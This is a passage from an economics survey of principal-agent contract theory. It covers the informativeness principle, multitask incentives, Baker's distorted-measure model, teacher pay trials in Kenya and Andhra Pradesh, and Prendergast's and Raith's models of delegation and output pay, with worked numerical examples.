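Pay for luck is therefore weaker evidence of bad contracts than it first seems. The evidence would be strongest when the executive cannot usefully respond to the shock, has no dealings with the comparison firms, and could not easily leave.

### Temptations that are not nearby

The incentive constraint covers every alternative open to the agent, but Holmström's proof checks only that he cannot gain by working slightly more or slightly less, a shortcut called the first-order approach. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, point out that this shortcut is often wrong. An academic tempted to skip work, for example, considers staying at home for the day, not leaving a minute early. Some choices, such as which strategy to follow or whom to promote, have no natural order, so "slightly less" has no meaning. The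 best-known conditions that justify the shortcut are also restrictive. When output is effort plus noise, they require larger values of the noise to be more likely than smaller ones, which rules out the bell curve.

This can make an informative signal worthless. In one of their cases, a manager can invest in a project that suits the firm, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that interests him. His hours in the office are good evidence of whether he is shirking. But a manager with a pet project is in the office too, so a bonus for hours would reward him as much as a manager who invests in the suitable project. If the pet project is his main temptation, the contract should not depend on his hours, and the firm needs to audit his investments.

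Input measures are especially exposed to this problem, because many of them, like hours and visit counts, are good at catching one particular failing.

The natural fix is to require that a signal help distinguish the intended action from every alternative. Chaigneau and colleagues call such a signal globally informative, and they found that even this isn't always enough. Their example is abstract, but its numbers could describe a salesperson who should visit both doctors and pharmacies and can save the same effort by skipping either. The manager sees whether the month was good or bad, and whether sales were mainly of prescription or over-the-counter drugs. If the salesperson visits both, each of the four combinations has a 25% chance. If he skips the pharmacies, the chance of a good month with mainly over-the-counter sales drops to 12.5%, while the chance of a good month with mainly prescription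 sales stays at 25%. If he skips the doctors, these two figures swap. In both cases, the chance of each kind of bad month rises to 31.25%.

So the mix of sales is strong evidence of which visits he skipped. To stop him skipping the pharmacies, the manager would have to pay more after a good over-the-counter month, and to stop him skipping the doctors, more after a good prescription month. But the two shortcuts are equally tempting, so using the mix to deter one makes the other more attractive by the same amount, and varying pay with the mix only adds risk. The best contract gives him a utility of 5 after any good month and −3 after any bad one.

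The example depends on an exact tie. If skipping the doctors were slightly more tempting, the manager would gain by paying a little more for prescription months. Chaigneau and colleagues proved that a globally informative signal is always valuable except in coincidences of this kind, which have probability zero if the parameters vary at random. Holmström's principle therefore holds without the shortcut, but the signal has to be informative about whatever the agent is actually tempted to do.

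### Floors, caps and simple contracts

The 1979 proof also assumes that the principal can raise or lower pay after any result, but often she can't. A salesperson already on the minimum wage can't be paid less after a bad week, and an executive whose company has collapsed will lose her job whatever the investigation finds.

In the earlier example with a floor of $800 a week, the salesperson was risk-neutral, got a $500 bonus per order and earned a rent of $200. Suppose the supervisor rates visits only after weeks without an order, the kind of saving Holmström suggests. The ratings are informative but worthless to the manager. After a lost week the salesperson is already at the floor, so she cannot punish a poor rating. She could pay for a good one, but a lost week with a good rating is still more likely when the salesperson coasts than when they prepare, so paying for it would weaken the incentive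 to prepare.

If the supervisor instead rates visits after weeks with an order, the manager can pay the bonus only when there is both an order and a good rating. Both occur 72% of the time if he prepares and 20% if he coasts, so a bonus of about $385 is enough, and the rent falls from $200 to $77. When pay has a floor, the manager should therefore have visits rated after weeks with an order.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints*, worked out the general rule. When the agent is risk-neutral and pay has a floor and a cap, the best contract pays the minimum below some level of output and the maximum above it. The principal can use a signal only to move that threshold, so the signal has value only if it changes the evidence about effort at exactly that level of output. The paper applies this rule to a firm with debt. If a manager's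 effort affects how badly the firm defaults, its credit rating is evidence of her effort after a default, but the lenders then take everything and she gets nothing. If the firm stays solvent and the rating depends only on outside events, such as a customer's bankruptcy, it is not evidence of her effort. Her pay should therefore not depend on the rating, even though the rating is informative after a default.

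On this account, companies should filter luck out of decisions about middling results, where pay can still rise or fall, but need not do so for extreme outcomes, such as when deciding whether to fire someone after a disaster. That may explain why real contracts use fewer measures than the original principle suggests, although Chaigneau and colleagues stress that they don't claim real contracts are efficient.

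Holmström warned that an informative signal may be useless if the principal limits herself to simple contracts. Suppose a signal shows whether a month was calm or turbulent but not whether luck was good or bad. The signal is informative because high sales in a calm month are better evidence of effort. But a contract that just adds a fixed number of dollars per unit of each measure gains nothing from it. To use the signal, the principal has to change the sales bonus itself from month to month. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2022), in *How should performance signals affect contracts?*, studied such adjustments for managers who get paid only above some threshold. A weak industry should lower the threshold. Low volatility should lower a high threshold and raise a low one.

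### Choosing between two measures

A principal can use the principle to decide whether to add a measure to those she has, but not to choose between two measures when she can have only one. Holmström doubted that there was any general way to compare them except a strict criterion due to the statistician David Blackwell. By that criterion, one measure is better than another if adding random noise to the first would reproduce the second. Visits are better than sales, since visits plus an extra error of variance 0.75 would be exactly as informative as sales. But for many pairs of measures, neither is better by this criterion. One might be good for detecting gross negligence, for example, and the other for telling good work from excellent work.

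Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, revised in 2026, makes progress on this. Xia models a measure as a noisy report on the true outcome, and compares measures by the range of rewards, in terms of the agent's utility, that a principal can attach to the possible outcomes by paying on the measure. A measure that allows a wider range is always at least as good. The test for ranking one measure above another depends on what the principal wants. It is easiest to pass if she only cares which actions she can bring about at any cost, harder if she wants the lower cost with a risk-neutral agent whose pay has a floor, and hardest if she wants the lower cost with every kind of agent, including risk-averse ones.

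Blackwell's criterion is stricter than all of these, but Xia shows that it gives the same ranking as both cost comparisons whenever the measures have no redundant readings, which confirms Holmström's hunch for those cases. A reading is redundant if the principal could reproduce its effect on incentives by basing pay on the other readings.

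## Work with many tasks and measures that miss some of them

So far, visits and sales have been noisy measures of one thing, the salesperson's effort. But his job involves several tasks. He spends some hours taking orders at pharmacies, and these show up in the sales figures within days. He spends others explaining to doctors which patients should avoid a drug. This may protect the firm's reputation for years, but it doesn't appear in any figure. The firm wants him to do both, and a bonus on orders changes how he divides his time as well as how hard he works.

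Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage, when single-task models predict incentive pay almost everywhere.

### Equal pay for every task

In the simplest version, an hour is equally tiring whatever the agent spends it on, so his cost depends only on his total hours, t1 + t2. The contract can reward each task separately:

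pay = a + b1 × measure 1 + b2 × measure 2

Each measure equals the time he spends on that task plus noise. Suppose the salesperson earns an average of $5 for each hour on orders and $3 for each hour with doctors. Moving an hour from doctors to orders leaves him just as tired and $2 better off, so he moves all of them. He will do both tasks only if b1 = b2, which economists call the equal-compensation principle. He then adds hours until the last one costs him as much as it earns:

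b1 = b2 = C′(t1 + t2)

where C′ is the cost to him of one more hour.

A bonus on one task raises the cost of all the others. If the bonus on orders is worth $5 an hour, every hour the salesperson spends with a doctor costs him $5 in lost bonus, while on a flat salary it would cost him nothing.

The principle also links the strength of incentives across tasks. Suppose the firm needs the two tasks in a fixed proportion, one unit of total effort in that proportion is worth 1, and total effort T costs the salesperson T²/2. If both tasks pay the same rate b, he doesn't mind how he splits his time, so he can follow the manager's instructions. He chooses T = b, and his risk premium is r·b²·(s1 + s2)/2, where s1 and s2 are the variances of the noise in the two measures. The best rate is

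b = 1/(1 + r·(s1 + s2))

With r = 2 and a variance of 0.25 for orders, the manager would set a rate of 2/3 if orders were the whole job. If she also needs time with doctors and can measure it equally well, the best rate is 1/2. If the variance for time with doctors is 4, the best rate falls to about 0.1. She has to cut the bonus on orders, even though she measures them well, because she measures time with doctors badly.

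### When a fixed wage is best

If the second measure gets worse without limit, the best common rate falls to zero. An agent who dislikes every minute of work would then do nothing, but Holmström and Milgrom think most jobs are not like this. In their model, people get some pleasure from working up to a certain number of hours and need a bonus only to work longer. Within those hours, an agent on a fixed wage is willing to divide his time as the principal asks.

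Their example is a homeowner who hires a building contractor. She can measure how quickly he finishes, but not the care he takes, which includes his courtesy, attention to detail and the quality of his advice. Suppose he will happily work 40 hours, and the job is worth $100 × √(hours on care × hours on speed) to her. On a fixed fee he follows her wishes and spends 20 hours on each, which produces $2,000 of value. If she adds a bonus of $1 for each hour's worth of speed, each hour he spends on care loses him $1, so he spends none on it and the job is worth nothing to her. A larger bonus would get her more speed but still no care. Penalising speed doesn't help either, because he would then stop trying to finish on time.

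The best linear contract in this model is therefore a fixed fee, even if the contractor is risk-neutral and the homeowner can measure his speed perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and monitor its quality. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that remodelling contracts may also lack them because homeowners often change their plans halfway through, which would void a deadline.

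The result is extreme because the contractor is exactly indifferent between an hour of care and an hour of speed, so the smallest bonus tips him all the way. Most people are less pliable. Holmström and Milgrom also work out a case in which the tasks only partly compete, using a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test measures, and thinking skills, which no test measures. The best bonus on the test is

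b = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s·(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the values of one more unit of basic skills and thinking skills, respectively. C11 and C22 measure how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. C12 measures how much doing more of one task adds to the difficulty of the other. Each extra unit of basic skills displaces C12/C22 units of thinking skills, so the numerator is the value of the extra unit minus the value of the thinking skills it displaces.

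The table below gives the best bonus for r = 2, s = 1, C11 = C22 = 1 and B1 = 1.

| How the tasks interact | Thinking skills worth as much (B2 = 1) | Thinking skills worth three times as much (B2 = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| They make each other easier (C12 = −0.5) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| They are independent (C12 = 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| They compete (C12 = 0.5) | 0.2 | −0.2 |

In the bottom right cell, the school would want to pay the teacher less when scores rise. But she could lower her class's scores without any effort, so in practice the best bonus is zero, even if the test were perfectly reliable.

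The formula applies only if the teacher would teach some thinking skills without extra pay. If she taught none, a bonus on basic skills could not displace any. The harm a bonus can do therefore depends on how much unrewarded work people already do.

### Changing the job

The principal can encourage a task by paying for it or by removing whatever competes with it. When she can't measure the task, she can only remove what competes with it, and some ways of doing that have little to do with pay.

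She can split the job. Holmström and Milgrom find that the principal should make one person responsible for each task, and should put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, even if the two workers are identical. The first worker then gets strong incentives. In a school, one teacher could drill basic skills for a bonus while another ran discussion classes on a fixed salary. (They needed some extra assumptions to prove this.)

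An employer can also forbid activities that compete with the work. A salesperson on commission already loses money by running errands during the day, so the firm doesn't need to forbid them. An official on a fixed salary loses no pay for time spent on personal business, which may be why offices have rules against personal phone calls.

Changing who owns the assets has a similar effect. Holmström and Milgrom cite figures from fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which ran about 30% of their restaurants themselves and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value, which gives him a strong reason to look after it, so he needs an equally strong reason to sell. A salaried manager has little financial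 reason to look after the restaurant, so a large sales bonus would draw his attention away from it. Studies of electronics firms also fit this account. The best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent ones was how hard it was for the firm to measure an individual's sales.

Finally, the principal can hire an agent who cares about the tasks she measures badly. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that when a company can measure its financial returns better than its social impact, its investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than they do. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) similarly argues that strong incentives pull resources towards whatever the firm measures well, and that raising the reward for the badly measured part would only encourage gaming, so it helps to choose agents who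 care more about that part. In the salesperson's case, the firm could hire someone who enjoys talking to doctors. If he would give up $5 to spend an hour with them, the firm can pay $5 an hour for orders without making him stop talking to the doctors.

### A measure that points the wrong way

Often the principal has a single number that responds to everything the agent does, but in the wrong proportions. The economist George Baker studied this problem, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, apply a simple version of his model to teachers. (In Baker's original, the agent also knows privately which actions will raise the measure.)

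The agent chooses two actions, e1 and e2, at a cost of (e1² + e2²)/2. The principal's gain from them and the measure she can use are

value = f1·e1 + f2·e2

measure = g1·e1 + g2·e2 + noise

The vector f = (f1, f2) lists what each action is worth to the principal, and g = (g1, g2) lists how much each one moves the measure. If pay is a + b × measure, one more unit of the first action earns the agent b·g1 and costs him e1, so he chooses e1 = b·g1 and, likewise, e2 = b·g2. By changing b, the principal can get more or less of both actions, but always in the ratio g1 to g2.

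Write f·g for f1·g1 + f2·g2, and |g|² for g1² + g2². The value is then b·(f·g), the agent's cost is b²·|g|²/2, and his risk premium is r·b²·s/2 as before. What remains is

surplus = b·(f·g) − b²·(|g|² + r·s)/2

Raising b slightly adds f·g and takes away b·(|g|² + r·s). These are equal at

b = f·g / (|g|² + r·s)

and the surplus at that strength is (f·g)² / (2·(|g|² + r·s)).

Suppose both actions are worth the same, f = (1, 1), and the measure misses the second one completely, g = (1, 0). Without noise, the best strength is 1. The agent then supplies one unit of the first action and none of the second. His work is worth 1 and costs him 0.5, so the surplus is 0.5. At the first best he would supply one unit of each, worth 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. The contract loses half the possible surplus even though the measure has no noise, and even if the agent is risk-neutral.

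The table compares this measure with one that responds to both actions but is noisy. The agent's dislike of risk is r = 2.

| Measure | Noise variance | Strength b | Actions | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | – | – | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Misses the second action | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Misses the second action | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 and 0 | 0.167 |
| Responds to both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
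| Responds to both | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 |

A perfectly precise measure of half the job is as good here as a measure of the whole job with a variance of 1. If the measure of the whole job is any noisier, the principal should use the precise one. Many choices between an input measure and an output measure are similar, such as choosing between visits, which are precise but partial, and profit, which is complete but noisy. If the agent didn't mind risk, the measure of the whole job would reach the first best at any level of noise, while the partial one would still give only 0.5.

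Distortion depends on the angle between f and g when they are drawn as arrows from the same point. Without noise, the contract achieves a share of the first-best surplus equal to the square of the cosine of this angle. For f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), the angle is 45 degrees, so the share is one half. The length of g does not affect the share, since the principal can always adjust b to compensate.

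At 90 degrees, f·g is zero and the measure is useless on its own. Suppose the salesperson's two actions are getting round his territory quickly and answering doctors' questions fully, each counted from the level he would choose on a flat salary. The firm values both equally, so f = (1, 1). The measure is the number of visits, which goes up when he travels quickly and down when he stays to answer questions, so g = (1, −1). Then f·g = 1 − 1 = 0, and the best strength is zero. If the manager paid for visits at a strength of 1, the salesperson would travel more quickly and cut his answers short. The firm's gain and loss would cancel, but his effort would cost him 1, so the surplus would be −1.

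But a measure that is useless alone can still be valuable alongside another. If the manager also has a tracker that records only how much ground he covers, with g = (1, 0), then ground covered minus visits exactly measures the time he gives to questions. If she pays 2 for each unit of ground covered and deducts 1 for each visit, she gets one unit of each action and achieves the first best, at least without noise. This agrees with the informativeness principle, by which a signal's value depends on what else is in the contract.

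### Paying teachers for test scores in Kenya

Moving from visits to an output measure doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can often raise the output measure by other means. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, collect examples from American schools. Virginia school districts served lunches with more calories on days when pupils took important tests. An estimated 4–5% of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat. In Kentucky, scores on the test that decided teachers' rewards rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, a large gain, but scores on a separate test rose much less. (For scale, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a middling pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.)

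Their own study was a randomised trial in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools chosen at random from 100 that the education ministry considered in need of help. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. Schools could win them for either a high average score or an improved one in the government's district exams for grades 4 to 8, and 24 of the 50 schools won something.

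The charity tried to close the obvious loopholes. It counted only pupils who had enrolled before the programme started, so that schools couldn't gain by recruiting strong pupils. It also gave a very low score to any pupil who missed the exam, so that teachers wouldn't encourage weak pupils to stay away or drop out.

The effects in the second year, compared with the other 50 schools, were as follows.

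| Outcome | Effect of the prizes |
|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Pupils sitting the government exam | +7.0 percentage points |
| Government exam score of those who sat it | +0.14 standard deviations (weakly significant) |
| Score on a separate exam that didn't count | −0.02 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Pupils dropping out | −0.8 percentage points (not significant) |
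| Teacher attendance | +0.2 percentage points (not significant) |
| Schools' reports of exam preparation sessions | +7.4 percentage points |

About two-thirds of the gain on the formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. A pupil who missed it counted as about 13 points on average, and a pupil who sat it scored 38 on average, so each one the teachers persuaded to turn up added about 25 points. Seven more pupils in every hundred sat the exam, which raised the formula score by 0.14 standard deviations, while better scores among those who took it added only 0.08. The penalty for absent pupils had closed one loophole, but it also gave teachers this easier way to raise the score. In Baker's terms, getting an enrolled pupil into the exam room had a large effect on the measure (g) and almost none on the real goal (f).

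Some of the rest also seems to come from exam technique. Pupils in the prize schools did better on multiple-choice questions relative to fill-in-the-blank questions, and teachers had told them in preparation sessions never to leave a multiple-choice question unanswered. A year after the programme ended, the gain on the formula had disappeared.

This is good evidence that teachers found easy ways to raise the measure, but weaker evidence that they neglected anything to do so. If teachers had moved a fixed amount of attention towards what the prizes rewarded, homework, attendance and scores on the separate exam should have got worse, but none did measurably. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out moderate gains in real learning, and the gap between the gains on the two exams isn't statistically significant. Glewwe and colleagues add that a permanent programme might have led teachers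 to put more effort into real learning.

### A better result in India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman ran a larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and found no such distortion. They offered bonuses in 200 randomly chosen government primary schools and compared them with 100 others. In half of the bonus schools, each teacher's bonus depended on their own pupils' scores, and in the other half it depended on the whole school's scores. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average maths and language scores, above a 5-point threshold in the first year. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

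After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in science (0.11) and social studies (0.18), for which their teachers got no bonus. The gains were about as large on new questions as on questions repeated from earlier tests, and about as large on questions that tested understanding as on standard textbook exercises. Pupils were no more likely to miss the tests than those in the other schools. Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute the gains in science and social studies to better language and maths, because little of those gains remained once they took language and maths into account.

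Muralidharan and Sundararaman offer a possible explanation for why the two trials differed. Their version of Baker's model favours a bonus, even if it leads teachers to coach for the test, when coaching is nearly as useful as good teaching or when teachers do little work to begin with. They think the first condition is plausible in India, where exams dominate schooling. To illustrate the second, suppose an hour of coaching teaches half as much as an hour of good teaching, and a bonus makes every teacher coach for six hours a day. Each teacher then achieves the equivalent of three hours of good teaching, which is less than before for a teacher who used to teach well for five hours but more for one who used to teach well for two. In India, a national survey found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching.

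Low effort can't be the whole explanation, because about 20% of the Kenyan teachers were absent too. The design of the measure probably mattered more. The Kenyan exams were almost entirely multiple choice, but multiple-choice questions made up less than half of any Indian test, and the testing firm deliberately included unfamiliar questions. In India, an absent pupil reduced a teacher's bonus by little more than a pupil who made no progress, so teachers had less to gain from getting more pupils to take the test. The stakes were also higher on average in India, as about half the Kenyan schools won nothing. Individual bonuses in India produced a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for school-wide bonuses, and Kenya had only school-wide prizes.

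Glewwe and colleagues suspect that exam technique could also explain the Indian gains in unpaid subjects, since some of those questions were multiple choice. But in the paid subjects, pupils gained about as much on the other questions as on the multiple-choice ones, which is evidence against this. The Indian figures were collected while the bonuses were still running, so it is harder to tell whether the learning lasts. Muralidharan and Sundararaman note that the gains from almost all education programmes fade once the programmes end, so the fading in Kenya may not be a sign of coaching. Glewwe and colleagues, however, cite other programmes in the same part of Kenya whose gains persisted.

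The Indian trial also shows how an input measure can miss what matters. Pupils in the bonus schools learned more, but observers found no significant difference between these schools and the others on any item they recorded, such as whether the teacher used the blackboard, asked questions or set homework. The observers visited unannounced and sat at the back of classrooms for 20 to 30 minutes. Teachers were actively teaching in 42% of visits to the bonus schools and 43% of visits to the others.

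In interviews, 64% of teachers in the bonus schools said they had done special preparation for the tests, against 32% elsewhere. They were also more likely to mention extra classes outside school hours (16% against 5%) and twice as likely to mention practice tests. Such answers aren't always reliable. In Kenya, 75% of teachers said they were assigning more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no increase. The Indian answers are more credible because pupils generally learned more when their teachers reported these activities. Classroom observers couldn't see classes held outside school hours, and their visits ended in February, probably before most of the practice tests. The observers' form also recorded whether a teacher did something, but not how well. Bonuses based on that form would have paid the two groups of teachers about the same.

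## What the agent knows and the principal does not

The designer of the observers' form in Andhra Pradesh had to decide in advance which teaching practices to record. A teacher who spends all day with a class may know better than the designer what those pupils need this week. In most of the models so far, the principal knows which actions she wants and only has trouble getting the agent to take them. When the agent has specific knowledge like the teacher's, output pay has an advantage even if the principal can measure effort perfectly.

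### Assigning a task or delegating it

Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, describes a construction company that pays its manager in Canada a salary with a small bonus but ties its Armenian manager's pay to the project's profit. The linear model predicts instead that profit should affect pay more in Canada, where it measures what the manager did more precisely. Headquarters knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions there and checks that the manager carries them out. In Armenia it doesn't know which decisions are right, so it leaves them to the manager and has no good way to judge him except by profit.

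In Prendergast's model the agent works on one of several tasks, and only he knows how profitable each one currently is. The principal knows only that each task's profitability varies around the same average with standard deviation σ. The agent also has a favourite task, worth a small amount B to him, and she doesn't know which it is. Both are risk-neutral. She can measure his effort at a cost of m_e or his output at a higher cost of m_y.

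If she pays for effort, he works as hard as she wants, but on his favourite task. If she pays him the full value of his output, he works equally hard on the most profitable task. With two tasks and normally distributed profits, the better task beats the average by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The agent now gets his favourite only half the time, which costs him B/2 on average, and she has to make that up to him. Output pay is therefore better if

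σ/√π > m_y − m_e + B/2

Suppose a salesperson can spend the week in either of two towns. Measuring his sales costs the firm $90 more than checking his hours, and he would give up $20 to be in the town he prefers. The right-hand side is then $90 plus half of $20, or $100, so the manager should pay for sales if σ is above about $177. If σ is $50, his choosing the better town adds only $28 on average, and she should pay for hours. If σ is $300, it adds $169, and she should pay for sales.

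A third town lowers the threshold to about $122, because the best of three exceeds the average by more than the best of two does. Prendergast concludes that complex jobs should have more output pay. Multitask theory suggests the opposite, because complex jobs include more work that nobody can measure. The answer depends on whether the job has a good overall measure.

The manager gains less from his knowledge if she already has a fair idea of which town is better. Suppose the profit from each of two towns can fall anywhere within $300 of its average. If the averages are equal, letting him choose adds $100. If one town's average is $200 higher, letting him choose adds only about $30 over sending him there. If the gap is $600, it adds nothing.

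Intermediate arrangements are possible. At moderate uncertainty, the principal may do best to rule out the least promising tasks, let the agent choose among the rest and still pay for effort. She could also ask the agent for suggestions. In one scheme with three tasks, he proposes two, one he likes and one that is best for her, and she picks between them at random. This raises the threshold for output pay from $122 to about $221 in the example, but high enough uncertainty still favours output pay.

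Prendergast adds that a similar argument works even when the agent knows no more than the principal. In a new firm, nobody may know what an employee should be doing next month. A contract that listed his tasks would need constant rewriting, whereas one tied to the firm's results could stay as it is.

### Does riskier work come with weaker incentives?

Prendergast collected studies that tested the linear model's prediction about risk, and counted only results that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

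| Group | Less output pay when risk is higher | More output pay when risk is higher | No clear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchising | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The executive pay studies mostly tested whether executives owned a smaller share of their company when its returns were more volatile. The sharecropping studies tested whether farmers kept less of the harvest when yields or profits were more variable, and found that they kept more. The franchising studies tested whether chains in riskier settings preferred to run their own outlets, where managers have weaker incentives, and none found this.

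A 1971 sharecropping study by C. H. Hanumantha Rao compared rice and tobacco farmers in Andhra Pradesh. Tobacco yields were much less predictable than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole crop, which exposed them to all the risk. Rao's explanation was that tobacco farmers had more decisions to make. A 10% rise in the price of rice relative to other crops expanded the area planted with rice by less than 1%, because land suited to rice usually suits little else. Fixed rents gave tobacco farmers, who could respond to prices, a reason to do it well.

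Franchising allows a closer test because the decision to franchise transfers control, while the royalty rate determines how much of the sales the franchisee keeps. If uncertainty matters mainly through delegation, it should affect whether chains franchise but not necessarily the royalty rate. Francine Lafontaine found in 1992 that chains franchised significantly more where bankruptcy was more likely, but found no significant link between risk and the royalty rate. Eight other results all show that chains franchise more when outlets are hard to supervise, for example because they are far from headquarters or in rural areas.

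These results also fit other explanations. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini argued that farmers who don't mind risk may choose riskier crops and would also accept stronger incentives. After allowing for this matching, they found that wealthier farmers, who can better withstand a bad harvest, were more likely to rent, as the theory of risk-bearing predicts. Protection from losses could also produce a positive link between risk and incentives, as Budde and Kräkel showed. The studies make it doubtful that risk is the main factor in pay, but most can't show that specific knowledge is, because few of them recorded how much discretion people had.

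Prendergast suggests that executives don't follow the pattern because their boards seldom constrain them. If all chief executives have similar freedom, greater uncertainty can't lead to more delegation.

### When uncertainty makes results easier to fake

In the town example, the extra $90 for measuring sales stands for any loss that output pay causes. Prendergast shows how such a loss could arise when an agent can either work or pad the figures. Suppose that effort e costs the agent e²/2 and that padding the figures by the same amount costs him as much. The principal then does best to pay him only half the value of each reported unit. The agent puts equal effort into real work and padding, and the surplus from his effort falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

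If a loss like this is equally large everywhere, it only raises the threshold. But the Armenian manager may find it easier to doctor his accounts if accounting is less standardised in Armenia. Prendergast also gives the example of a surgeon who is judged on mortality and avoids risky patients. Colleagues would notice this for appendectomies, which follow well-known guidelines, but might not for experimental operations.

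Suppose the measure gives too much credit for effort in some circumstances and too little in others, and only the agent knows which. If the credit for a unit of effort averages one with variance v, the surplus from effort falls from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 + v). Let v equal 10σ², so that the measure gets worse quickly as uncertainty rises, and assume that measuring output costs no more than measuring effort and that B is negligible. Input pay yields 0.5 at every level of uncertainty, while output pay yields 0.51 at σ = 0.1 and 0.42 at σ = 0.5. Over this range, more uncertainty favours input pay, as in the linear model.

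At σ = 1 output pay yields 0.61 and again beats input pay. In this formula, a bad measure can at most eliminate the value of the agent's effort, while the value of choosing the right task keeps growing with uncertainty. This result is fragile, because the best rate of output pay at σ = 1 is only about 0.09, and even a mild preference for another task could lead the agent to choose the wrong one.

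Prendergast therefore expects output pay to rise with uncertainty only in lines of work with good measures of results, such as farming and franchising.

### Mixing input and output pay

Prendergast's agent is risk-neutral, and the principal in the main model pays for effort or for output, but not both. In Raith's model, the agent is risk-averse and the principal can pay for both. Productivity is either 1 + t or 1 − t, where t is how much it varies. After signing the contract, the agent gets a private signal of quality k about whether productivity will be high or low. The optimal contract bases some pay on output even if the principal can measure effort perfectly.

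A simplified case shows why. Suppose output is effort times productivity, plus noise, and effort e again costs e²/2. Productivity is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability (t = 0.5), and the signal is always right (k = 1). If the agent ignores the signal, his best choice is one unit of effort every week, for an average surplus of 0.5. If he adapts, he supplies 1.5 units in a good week and 0.5 in a poor one, for a surplus of 1.125 or 0.125. The average is 0.625, so adapting is worth 0.125.

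(For other values the gain is k²t²/2, if k is defined so that the signal moves the agent's estimate of productivity to 1 + kt or 1 − kt. With k = 0.5 it falls to about 0.03.)

An agent paid only for effort works equally hard in both weeks, because an hour earns him the same in each. Paying him for output makes him adapt, but it exposes him to the noise. With r = 2 and a noise variance of 1, as in the earlier examples, the risk premium for full output pay is 1, eight times the gain from adapting.

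Now suppose the principal pays b for each unit of output and 1 − b for each unit of effort. The agent supplies 1 + 0.5b in a good week and 1 − 0.5b in a poor one, so his average effort is right whatever b is. The best output rate is

b = t²/(t² + r·s)

| Contract | Output rate | Effort rate | Effort in a good and a poor week | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort only | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
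| Best mix | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1.06 and 0.94 | 0.012 | 0.514 |
| Output only | 1 | 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 | −0.375 |

The right amount of effort here depends on something only the salesperson knows, and output pay gets him to act on it. A little output pay is always worthwhile, because the risk premium on a low output rate is tiny. The informativeness principle seemed to imply that sales should drop out of the contract once the manager can measure effort exactly, but that argument assumed she knew how much effort she wanted.

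In this example the mix adds less than 3% to the surplus. Output pay matters more if there is less noise or the agent is less risk-averse. With r = 2, full output pay would beat pure effort pay if the noise variance were below 0.125.

Even this comparison is too favourable to output pay, because it omits the risk from varying productivity. The agent signs before he knows whether the week will be good. Under full output pay, he is better off by 1 in a good week than in a poor one, even after subtracting his extra effort, and with r = 2 he would give up about 0.22 to avoid that gamble. This is more than the 0.125 gained from adapting, so full output pay is worse than effort pay even without noise. The best mix of the two still helps, but its output rate falls to about 0.09 and its gain falls from 0.014 to 0.011. The comparison also omits the cost of measuring effort, and including it would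 favour output pay.

Nanba (2020), in *The Weak Relationship Between Uncertainty and Incentives in Linear Contracts*, avoids the risk from productivity by giving the agent two activities, one of which always has high productivity and the other low. The agent learns only which is which. An example is a salesperson who knows which of his two towns will be busy this week. His expected pay is the same whichever town it is, so noise is his only risk.

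With the same numbers as before, the best contract pays 0.2 per unit of output and 0.8 per unit of effort. The salesperson puts 1.1 units of effort into the busy town and 0.9 into the quiet one. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, the output rate falls to about 0.06 and the effort rate rises to 0.94, but his total effort stays at 2. Nanba's main result is that noise and risk aversion change how the principal motivates the agent, but not how hard he works. This result depends on the principal measuring effort perfectly at no cost.

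In this model, noise lowers the pay rate on output, while greater variation in productivity raises it, because the agent's knowledge becomes more valuable. A study that measures risk by the volatility of a company's returns or a farm's profits probably picks up both kinds of uncertainty. That would help explain why the studies of risk and pay found no consistent pattern.

### Knowledge the agent can use against the principal

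Raith's output measure is noisy, but it rises and falls with what the principal gets. Baker's 1992 model drops that assumption. The resulting distortion resembles the one that arises when an agent has several tasks, except that the measure may be misleading at certain times rather than for certain tasks, and the agent knows when. Autor's *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk* (2003) gives the derivation.

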